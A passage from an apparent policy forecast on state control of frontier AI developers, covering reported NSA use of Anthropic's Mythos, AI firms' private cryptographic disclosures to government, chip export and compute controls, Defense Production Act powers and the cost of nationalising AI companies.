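The power to exclude a company may grow at the same time. As more software includes frontier models, more of a developer's customers will be federal contractors or will supply one. A ban that covers a model in all those products could cost the developer far more than its own government contracts are worth. The cost depends heavily on the courts. Under Lin's ruling, officials can't extend a dispute over contract terms to a contractor's unrelated business. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act makes it easier to start an exclusion but doesn't revive Hegseth's wider boycott.

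Military dependence weakens the government's leverage as long as it has no good substitute. Replacing Claude took about seven months even with three large competitors available. In April, weeks after the designation, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss collaborating on Mythos, Anthropic's best model, and some agencies reportedly began using it.

One developer might reach AGI well before the others. If the military urgently needed that model, excluding its maker would hurt the military more than the company. Officials who couldn't accept the company's terms would then have a strong reason to compel it to supply the model, as Hegseth threatened to do in February. The company could stay private, but it would no longer be free to refuse the military.

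## Informal ties between AI companies and security agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) kept using Anthropic's most powerful model even though its parent department, the Department of War, had banned the company. By June 2026, Anthropic reportedly had engineers working inside the agency. Officials and executives worked out the terms privately, with no published rule, because each side had something the other wanted.

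Informal ties matter to the forecast because they could give a government most of what it would want from owning an AI company. Officials may see little point in a takeover if they hear about new models early, use the best ones themselves and can get a launch delayed by asking. The company stays private, but outsiders can't easily tell which of its decisions the government influenced.

### How the ties work

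| Channel | What the state gains | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials on the board or staff | A contact who understands its worries | Advice on what officials want, and introductions |
| Security clearances | Partners sworn to secrecy, and a permission it can withdraw | Classified work |
| Classified briefings | Action on a threat without a public explanation | Warning of spies and hackers |
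| Company staff working at an agency | Skills it can't easily hire | A customer that comes to depend on it |
| Early access to models | Time to use a new capability or defend against it | Expert feedback and goodwill |
| Private warnings before publication | Time to protect its own systems, and a say in the timing | Official backing for alarming news |

Hiring is the easiest channel to observe. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. In 2025 the US Army commissioned senior technologists from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir as part-time lieutenant colonels. These appointments don't prove that the companies take orders, since a developer that expects foreign spies to target its model weights has good reason to want a former NSA director on its board. But an official with a concern now knows someone at the company who will probably agree with it.

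Security clearances give the state more leverage over companies, because judges have rarely questioned a refusal to grant one since the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Clearances can also divide a company. For example, an executive might delay a model's launch after learning in a classified briefing that a foreign intelligence service is targeting it, but be unable to explain the delay to the engineers who built it.

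### The NSA and Mythos

*Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own testers found that a complete attack on a difficult Linux target took Mythos less than a day and cost under $2,000. The company called Mythos too dangerous for general release, gave it to about 40 organizations, and named 12 of them. On April 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was among the unnamed organizations.

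The evidence comes mostly from anonymous officials. In *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026), Reuters said it could not immediately verify the story, and the NSA later declined to confirm or deny a Financial Times report on the same relationship. But several outlets with their own sources have given compatible accounts, so the arrangement very likely exists.

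The NSA's use of Mythos seems to have widened. The agency first tried the model on its own systems and then looked for weaknesses in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were helping the agency prepare the model for offensive operations, which might include breaking into networks in China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up the software. In August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described tests of whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks. The civilian cyber defense agency CISA was reportedly also using Mythos to look for bugs in government code (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*).

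The NSA had a practical reason to prefer Anthropic to its competitors. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that intelligence agencies lacked enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, while Anthropic's Mythos could run on older ones. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles personally approved the arrangement.

A contract that the two sides were finalizing reportedly barred the model from processing Americans' data and apparently left out the "any lawful use" clause that had caused the Pentagon talks to fail. According to the New York Times, Anthropic had been willing in those talks to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on commercial bulk data about Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. If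 the final contract kept the reported terms, Anthropic won a limit much like one that Hegseth had publicly punished it for demanding.

However, the arrangement was fragile. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department's export order of June 12, as Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported. The agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, reportedly lost Mythos as well. The government apparently did not intend to cut off its own agency. The red teams had been authorized to use Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program, so their access also depended on whom the company chose to include.

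### Telling the government first

Some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure have mathematical weaknesses, which Anthropic and OpenAI discovered independently during tests of models they had not released. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had promptly told the US government and had since been in "close consultation on what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

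On December 2 the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. It urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are designed to resist quantum computers, and the weaknesses don't affect them. The next day Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said Britain had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The agency said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The companies identified themselves two days later.

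The two companies were sensible to go to the government first. A manufacturer can fix an ordinary software flaw once someone reports it, but a weakness in the underlying mathematics means replacing the affected systems, which can take years. Publishing the details would therefore have helped attackers long before it helped most users. The companies reported their mathematical discovery even though none of the state laws on frontier AI requires this.

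The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so between the private report and the public warning it could in principle have used the weaknesses to read messages that their senders thought were secure. No public evidence shows that it did. But the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't work out how long that interval was.

IBM once kept a similar secret. In 1974 its researchers were designing a cipher that later became a national standard, and they knew of a powerful method of attack now called differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the NSA, IBM didn't publish it. The academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method and published it around 1990, about 16 years later, and IBM's Don Coppersmith described the company's earlier knowledge in a 1994 article. This year's secret may not last nearly as long, because other developers'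 models will probably become good enough to find the same weaknesses.

### From telegrams to phone records

The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, described the longest-running American arrangement of this kind in its 1976 final report. Military censors had read international telegrams during the Second World War, and when the war ended the Army asked the three main telegraph companies to keep supplying copies. The executives feared that this was illegal. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured them that they would not be prosecuted or exposed, but he could promise this only for the Truman administration. His successor renewed the assurance in 1949, and the companies seem never to have sought another.

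The NSA inherited the program, known as SHAMROCK. In the program's last years, analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month, and the agency could pick out the messages of Americans on its watch lists. The program ended in May 1975, after 30 years, while Congress was investigating the agencies. Three years later Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required court orders for much of the surveillance inside the country.

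After the attacks of September 11, 2001, telephone companies again helped the NSA without court orders. According to a 2009 draft report by the agency's inspector general, which Edward Snowden later leaked, two companies had contacted the agency and asked how they could help. The New York Times exposed the program in December 2005, and customers filed dozens of lawsuits. In 2008 Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity. It also gave the surveillance a firmer legal basis, through written directives that a company could challenge in a secret court.

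The bulk collection of Americans' phone records also began in 2001 but lasted longer. A secret court approved it from 2006, and it ended in 2015, two years after Snowden revealed it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

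Routine oversight stopped none of these programs. Leakers, journalists or a special inquiry exposed them, and Congress then restricted or legalized what the companies had been doing. If AI follows this pattern, informal ties might last for years and then be formalized in law after a scandal, with the companies still privately owned.

### Do ties make a takeover less likely?

The history of the US telephone and telegraph systems gives some support to the idea that government influence can replace ownership. The government ran both systems for a year from August 1918, during and just after the First World War, but never did so again. The companies' cooperation gave the intelligence agencies most of what they asked for, although intelligence was only one of many considerations in deciding who ran the systems.

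The Cairo Review argues that China's government has less need to seize its AI companies because it can already steer them through party channels, security reviews and the allocation of computing power. A seizure could also drive away the researchers and slow the work that made the companies valuable. If a government with so much power over private business prefers influence to seizure, the US government has at least as much reason to prefer it.

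But copying telegrams cost RCA and ITT very little, and they could still sell their service to anyone. The limits on Fable 5 that officials wanted in June 2026 were far more expensive for Anthropic. The company reportedly already had engineers inside the NSA, but the Commerce Department still resorted to its export order. Ties seem to give the state access to a model much more reliably than they let it decide who else has access. With AGI, keeping the model from others might matter more to officials than using it.

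Informal ties could also make a government takeover easier. Officials learn through them which engineers are indispensable, how the models run and which agencies would suffer if a company cut them off. Officials would probably hesitate to seize a company if they knew none of this, but they might feel able to run it after working beside its engineers for a few years.

Officials may also start to think of the technology as the country's own. A recently departed senior official said that shutting down the NSA's use of Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That is one person's phrase, but it normally refers to weapons a country already owns. The Cairo Review lists military dependence among four developments that could push Washington toward tighter control, because a government that relies on a model for cyber operations will demand assured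 access and the right to override the company.

For now, the ties probably reduce the pressure for a takeover, since agencies are getting to use the models they want.

### Where the influence stops

A company can refuse a security agency's request for help. Joseph Nacchio, the chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, declined to give customers' call records to the NSA without legal process. He later said the government had retaliated by withholding contracts, but he never proved it, and a jury convicted him of insider trading in 2007. The NSA could manage without Qwest because larger telephone companies helped.

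Foreign ownership blocks most of these channels. A foreign-controlled company normally can't hold a US facility clearance without steps such as putting cleared US citizens between the owner and the classified work. The US government has almost no informal influence over a Chinese developer like DeepSeek. America's allies have a similar problem with American companies, which is why Britain heard about the cryptographic weaknesses from another government. Britain's AI Security Institute and the Australian Signals Directorate did get access to Mythos, but the June export order showed how quickly the US government could cut off foreign access to a model.

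Ties also depend on particular people. In April an administration official told Axios that there was progress with the White House but not with the Department of War. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) also reported that key officials saw Anthropic's leaders as "woke doomsters". Wiles's approval kept the NSA supplied, but a new chief of staff could withdraw it, just as Forrestal's successors could have abandoned his promise.

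Public exposure can turn companies against informal ties with security agencies. After Snowden's leaks, Google and Yahoo encrypted the traffic between their data centers to keep the NSA out. Frontier developers also sell to foreign businesses, and some of these customers may not like learning that the developers' engineers help American spies break into networks abroad.

### Nothing to appeal

A company that agrees to a request, as OpenAI did when it delayed the launch of GPT-5.6, has no order to contest. Outsiders can rarely sue either, because they may never hear of the request or be able to prove it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), decided a few months before Snowden's leaks began, the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to the 2008 surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was monitoring their communications or certainly would.

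Congress has more access than the courts, but much of what it learns comes from private conversations. In June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. According to Defense One, a US official then told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work had been a controlled test of internal networks. The public had no document showing which account was correct.

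Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, argues that contracts increasingly set the rules for military AI in place of laws and regulations (George Washington University, *Media Tip Sheet*, 2026). The reported ban on processing Americans' data is an example. The Americans it protects can't read or enforce the contract, and Anthropic and the NSA could agree to drop the clause.

The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to advanced models and regular consultation around major launches. Even when the officials' requests are reasonable, such unwritten expectations fit poorly with arm's-length regulation, which requires published rules.

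Congress could replace some of these requests with written orders, as it did for surveillance. Yahoo challenged such orders in 2007, under the short-lived law that came before the 2008 act. Yahoo lost, and the case stayed secret for years, but judges had to read the company's objections and explain their ruling.

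## Controlling chips, cloud services and power instead of companies

Purchasing terms and private requests work on companies that want something from the government. Controlling the computing power that trains and runs AI models could affect any frontier developer, including one that sells nothing to federal agencies. A government that tracked and licensed chips might see less need to put its own people inside the companies, which would make the forecast more likely to hold. But a developer can't operate without chips, so a government that controlled the supply could gain more power over it than a disclosure law or a contract gives.

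### Why compute is a point of leverage

Training a new frontier model takes a large building, whereas a finished model's weights fit on a few hard drives that a thief could carry off. To perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed. The H100 dates from 2022, and newer chips are faster. Officials can count such chips, inspect them and block their export.

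They also have few manufacturers to watch. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares AI with the nuclear trade, where each dual-use good under international control has 6 to 59 makers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. According to the paper, written in 2024, a single training run might use 10,000 times as many operations as GPT-4's by 2030. The data center would be very hard to hide because it would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people.

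### From the chip factory to the training run

A government can apply a different control at each link in the chain.

| Link | Possible control | US position, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Export license | In force for China; Congress may tighten it |
| Chip manufacture | Checks on who designed the chip | In force |
| Sale and shipment | Export license, sales records | In force |
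| Installed chips | Location checks, inspections | Nvidia requires some; Congress may make them compulsory |
| Data center | Power and land permits | Ordinary local permits, not aimed at AI models |
| Cloud rental | Identifying the customer | Ownership checks for overseas data centers |
| Training run | Report or permission above a threshold | No general federal duty |

Permits for power and land are the least developed of these controls. A county can delay a data center by refusing an air-quality permit for its gas turbines, but it has no authority to ask what models the chips will train. President Biden's January 2025 order on leasing federal land for AI data centers attached security conditions to the leases, but President Trump revoked it that July.

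Federal reporting requirements have also weakened. Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report large training runs and computing clusters to the government. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any large AI training those customers did. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, and the department does not appear to have finalized the cloud rule. A developer in California can therefore start a training run of any size without telling any federal agency.

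### The export rules

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing worldwide and controlled some model weights. The Trump administration never enforced it. It formally repealed the rule on November 19, 2026, and removed the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

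The same regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to close a large gap. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best American chips could still rent them in Malaysia. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A data center that starts serving such customers later needs a license too. Data centers already serving them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

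"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their top speed, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model from scratch, though 760 chips are plenty for adapting an existing model or serving it to users.

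The regulation also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think smugglers are likely to re-export them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

Most of this fits the standards of arm's-length regulation fairly well. The rule is public and covers every company in the same position. It took effect before public comment, which is open to anyone until January 19. Officials still have plenty of discretion, because they judge applications from data centers case by case and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Morrison Foerster also describes some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies as "contestable."

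The rule has very little effect on American developers at home. A chip sold and used inside the United States hasn't been exported, so OpenAI doesn't need a license for a data center in Texas. For the same reason, the rule apparently wouldn't cover a Chinese company that rented chips in Virginia.

### Bills on chips and their location

Congress may soon turn part of this policy into law. Leaders of both houses have agreed to attach three bills to the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

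- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

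The first bill would mostly limit the president. The Commerce Department currently decides case by case whether China may buy the H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell, though Nvidia has stopped selling it there. A ban written into law would prevent any administration from trading Blackwell sales for concessions from Beijing.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending a coded question that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away and can't be in mainland China. The chip industry's trade association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, said Nvidia representatives had told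 him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

The bill doesn't necessarily require this method. Rehman (2026) found in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that, under the version a House committee passed in March, the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead. A data center operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can borrow chips for the day or hide the ones it shouldn't have. The department would also have up to a year to impose any requirement.

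Nvidia acted first, saying on November 30 that it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Location checks would detect a server moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, but not engineers in Shenzhen using a server in Singapore over the internet, so the government also needs the rule on remote access.

### Megaspeed and the December hearings

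Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips, is under criminal investigation in the United States. According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export violations and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. By mid-November 2026, 17 months after the inspection, the government had announced no charges against Megaspeed.

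The government apparently never told Nvidia to stop. Nvidia says that Megaspeed was not on the department's blacklist and that Nvidia received no "is informed" letter about the company (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). A letter of this kind forced Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Investigators sometimes have good reason not to warn a seller, because the warning can alert the suspect. But even if the suspicions of 2024 were serious, Nvidia could lawfully keep supplying Megaspeed for months while the department investigated.

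Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions in Congress twice in the first week of December. Nvidia had only recently reinstated him (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). On December 1 he spent 11 hours in a closed interview with two House committees. In his prepared statement, he said that "to the best of my knowledge" Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. According to the committee's Republicans, Huang couldn't say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made.

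In his written statement for the Senate's public hearing on December 3, Huang said only that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips. Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that a later finding of diversion wouldn't contradict the new wording. Senators also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Scott said the committee had seen reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

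This suggests that export control depends heavily on the seller, though it doesn't prove that Megaspeed smuggled anything. The seller knows its customers and can cut one off within weeks, but it also earns money by not asking too many questions. The government's record is mixed. Prosecutors have charged 17 people in six other investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, which shows serious enforcement but is also evidence that a large number of chips got out.

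### What the controls have achieved

Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year. China legally gets few if any of Nvidia's best chips, but it still spends heavily on less advanced chips and chipmaking machines.

These figures don't show how far the controls have held back Chinese AI. They leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle, and nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with unrestricted access.

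### What a threshold of 10^26 can and can't do

Several laws use the number of operations used in training to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that models above 10^25 pose systemic risk. Regulators would rather measure danger directly, but they usually learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. They can estimate the number of operations beforehand from the chips and the planned training time. A high threshold also exempts almost all developers, because only a few companies can train at that scale, and each does so once or twice a year.

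The weakness is that methods improve. Suppose that in January 2027 it takes 10^26 operations to train a model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and that methods become three times as efficient each year. After *t* years, the same result takes 10^26 / 3^*t* operations:

| January | Operations for the same result | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1 |
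| 2028 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1/3 |
| 2029 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1/9 |
| 2030 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1/27 |

By 2028 a company could train the dangerous model without counting as a frontier developer in California, and by 2030 the model would be below the European threshold too.

A threefold gain in efficiency each year is close to the best-known measurement. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analyzed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over two years, the compute needed would fall to one eighth at the central estimate, less than a third at the slow end of the range, and about one twenty-eighth at the fast end. The data stop in 2023, before AI systems were doing much of the work of finding such improvements,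 so the present rate could well be faster.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes raising the threshold over time so that it keeps covering only a few frontier systems. That makes sense if the aim is to monitor the leading companies. To prevent anyone from acquiring a particular dangerous ability, the threshold would have to fall, and each year it would cover more companies with harmless models. The forecast is about the leaders, so a rising threshold suits it well enough, but someone else would have to deal with the companies two or three years behind.

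Better methods also limit how long an advantage in chips lasts. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present result in about 2.1 years. The leader would have a better model by then, but a model that can help build a biological weapon is still dangerous when a better one exists.

### Controlling inputs or controlling companies

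Compute controls can be much less intrusive than placing inspectors in a company's offices. The same paper describes a proposal in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators, by contrast, would see unreleased models and probably many trade secrets. But compute controls shift some of the intrusion to data centers' customers, because data centers now have to investigate who owns them.

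How quickly a control works depends on where officials apply it. A ban on new chips takes years to hurt a developer that already has a few hundred thousand of them, while cutting off a cloud account takes minutes. Orders to the company itself can work nearly as quickly, as the June order against Anthropic showed.

The biggest problem with these controls is that they are imprecise. The same chips can train a model that finds cancer drugs and one that attacks power grids, and an official can't distinguish the two by counting chips. In November, the Commerce Department exempted "commercial recommender systems" because it didn't want to stop online retailers from recommending products, so someone now has to check what the chips are really used for. An order to a company, by contrast, can apply to one model and leave everything else running.

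Compute controls are also easier to get around than controls on companies. Buyers can use front companies, rent abroad or split their work among several sites, although the November rule adds together data centers that are linked to work as one. Relabeling servers is far easier than moving a developer with thousands of employees out of San Francisco. For a developer based in America, then, compute controls work best as a way to check what it reports. If a company reports one large training run but its power use and chip count fit three, officials know to ask about the discrepancy.

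### The power to switch a developer off

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* goes further and proposes making access to large numbers of chips conditional on following the rules, so that only developers that accept oversight can do frontier training. American law has no such general scheme for domestic companies.

Regulation can remain at arm's length even when the regulator has the power to stop a business. Health inspectors close restaurants, but they do so under published rules, and the owner can usually keep any other restaurants open. But a developer that lost its compute would lose its research, products and income together, whatever it had done wrong. It might not survive long enough to win in court, since even Anthropic's urgent case against the Pentagon took months.

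Tern Labs, the invented company from the opening section, obeyed a White House official's phone calls because federal agencies provided half its revenue. If the official had to approve its chip deliveries, Tern would obey even without federal customers. A statute could prevent this by listing the violations that justify a cutoff, requiring officials to limit new chips first, and letting a judge suspend the order while the case continued. Control of compute would then resemble an ordinary license, but if officials could use it at their discretion, they would have little need to own the company.

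Cloud providers, like officials, can cut a developer off. The warning about Fable 5 that preceded the June export order reportedly came from Amazon's cloud division. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI, and that developers, providers and governments may end up sharing control over releases.

Amazon may well have acted responsibly in giving its warning. A cloud provider can notice misuse that officials would never see, and it has the engineers to understand it. But Amazon also sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's, and no published rule specified when it should report a customer, how good its evidence had to be, or whether it should give Anthropic time to fix the problem first. Developers are also unequally exposed to such reports, because Google and Meta run their own data centers and no outside provider is in a position to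 report them in the same way.

A cloud provider can also cut off a customer without government involvement. In January 2021 Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before taking it offline over violent posts, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service. Parler found another host and came back after about five weeks. A frontier developer would struggle to move that quickly because it would need to find a few hundred thousand spare chips.

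Amazon owed Parler only what their contract promised, but a government must respect constitutional rights. An official who wanted to stop a model might therefore prefer to ask its cloud provider to cut it off. The Supreme Court limited this tactic in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), which held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech for them. To use that ruling, a developer would have to find out about the request, then show that the official had threatened the provider and that the dispute was about speech rather than security.

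## Why a takeover would be hard: law, price and staff

Some officials might want to own a developer even if they already controlled its chips, because an owner can replace the managers and decide what the company researches. If the company refused to sell, the government would need legal authority to take it, money to pay its owners, and staff willing to keep working there.

### The steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 55 days later, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, and he gave the mills back. No statute allowed the seizure, and Congress had rejected a similar power in 1947.

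Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress opposes it.

A president who wanted to seize an AI company today would have fewer statutory powers than Truman had. The original Defense Production Act of 1950 let the president requisition property, or take it for public use and pay for it. Truman's lawyers considered this power but thought the procedure too slow. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let the power expire in 1953, along with powers over prices, labor disputes and credit. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, adds that Congress formally repealed it in 2009.

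One similar power survives in the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. But it covers only goods whose purchase Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the Energy Department, and a general-purpose AI model hardly fits that description.

### What the Defense Production Act still allows

The act's remaining powers let a president direct a company without owning it. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the government can clearly put its own orders ahead of a company's other business, and regularly does. The president can also require companies to accept contracts, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so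 judges have had little chance to define its limits.

The government's power under the act depends largely on whether the product it wants already exists. When Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February, he wanted Claude without its contractual limits on military use. The government could argue that this was the same model on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording on allocation arguably favors the government.

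A demand for the model weights would raise the same question. The government would have a stronger argument against a company that already installs models on classified systems than against one that sells only remote access.

An order to retrain a model or train a new one looks much more like a demand for a new product. The regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, though the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The government could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. The company could answer that forced retraining would make it express values it rejects, which raises an unsettled First Amendment question.

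Chips and data centers fit the act better, because they are scarce physical resources like the aluminum and copper that the government rationed in the 1950s. A president could probably make a cloud provider reserve capacity for a government training run. Staffing the run would be harder, because the act's priority power excludes employment contracts and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labor.

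| Step | Could a president do it without new legislation? |
|---|---|
| Put a government order first in the queue | Yes, while the act is in force |
| Reserve data-center capacity | Probably |
| Get an existing model without its usage limits | Disputed |
| Get a copy of the weights | Disputed |
| Order a model's retraining | Doubtful |
| Make particular researchers work | No |
| Seize an unwilling company | Very probably not |
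| Pay for a company | No, because Congress controls spending |

A company that received an order under the act would probably obey under protest, because refusing is a crime, and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order.

The act also has to stay in force. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved its expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, and President Trump signed the stopgap funding law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress will probably renew it again. It has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), although it let the act lapse as recently as the fall of 2025.

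A renewal could come with new limits. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would allow compulsory orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The president can declare a national emergency, which weakens this limit. The political limit may be stronger. After Hegseth's threat, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that using the act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). If a president used the act to seize control of a developer, Congress might not renew it.

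### What the owners would be owed

Congress could pass a law authorizing a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts usually interpret this as the property's market value at the time of the taking. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, so model weights and training methods very likely count too.

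OpenAI's valuation had reached about $1.4 trillion by the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic's was on a path to more than $2 trillion. Buying both would cost at least $3.4 trillion. By comparison, the defense bill for fiscal 2026 came to $900.6 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025).

| Fall in both valuations | Price of both companies | Years of defense spending |
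|---|---|---|
| None | $3.4 trillion | 3.8 |
| 50 percent | $1.7 trillion | 1.9 |
| 80 percent | $680 billion | 0.8 |
| 90 percent | $340 billion | 0.4 |

The table leaves out Google and Meta, whose AI work has no share price of its own. The government would have to either take the AI division alone, with a court estimating its value, or buy an enormous advertising business along with it.

These sums are huge, but Congress could raise them. It approved about $4.6 trillion of pandemic relief in 2020 and 2021. If the Treasury borrowed $3.4 trillion at 4.5 percent, the interest would be $153 billion a year, about a sixth of the defense bill, and the government would own two valuable companies in return. The Constitution also lets the government take property before paying for it, as long as the owners have a reliable way to claim compensation afterwards.

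Valuations can also change quickly. OpenAI's was $852 billion in March, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), so it rose by nearly two-thirds in about six months and could fall just as fast.

### Cheaper ways to take a company

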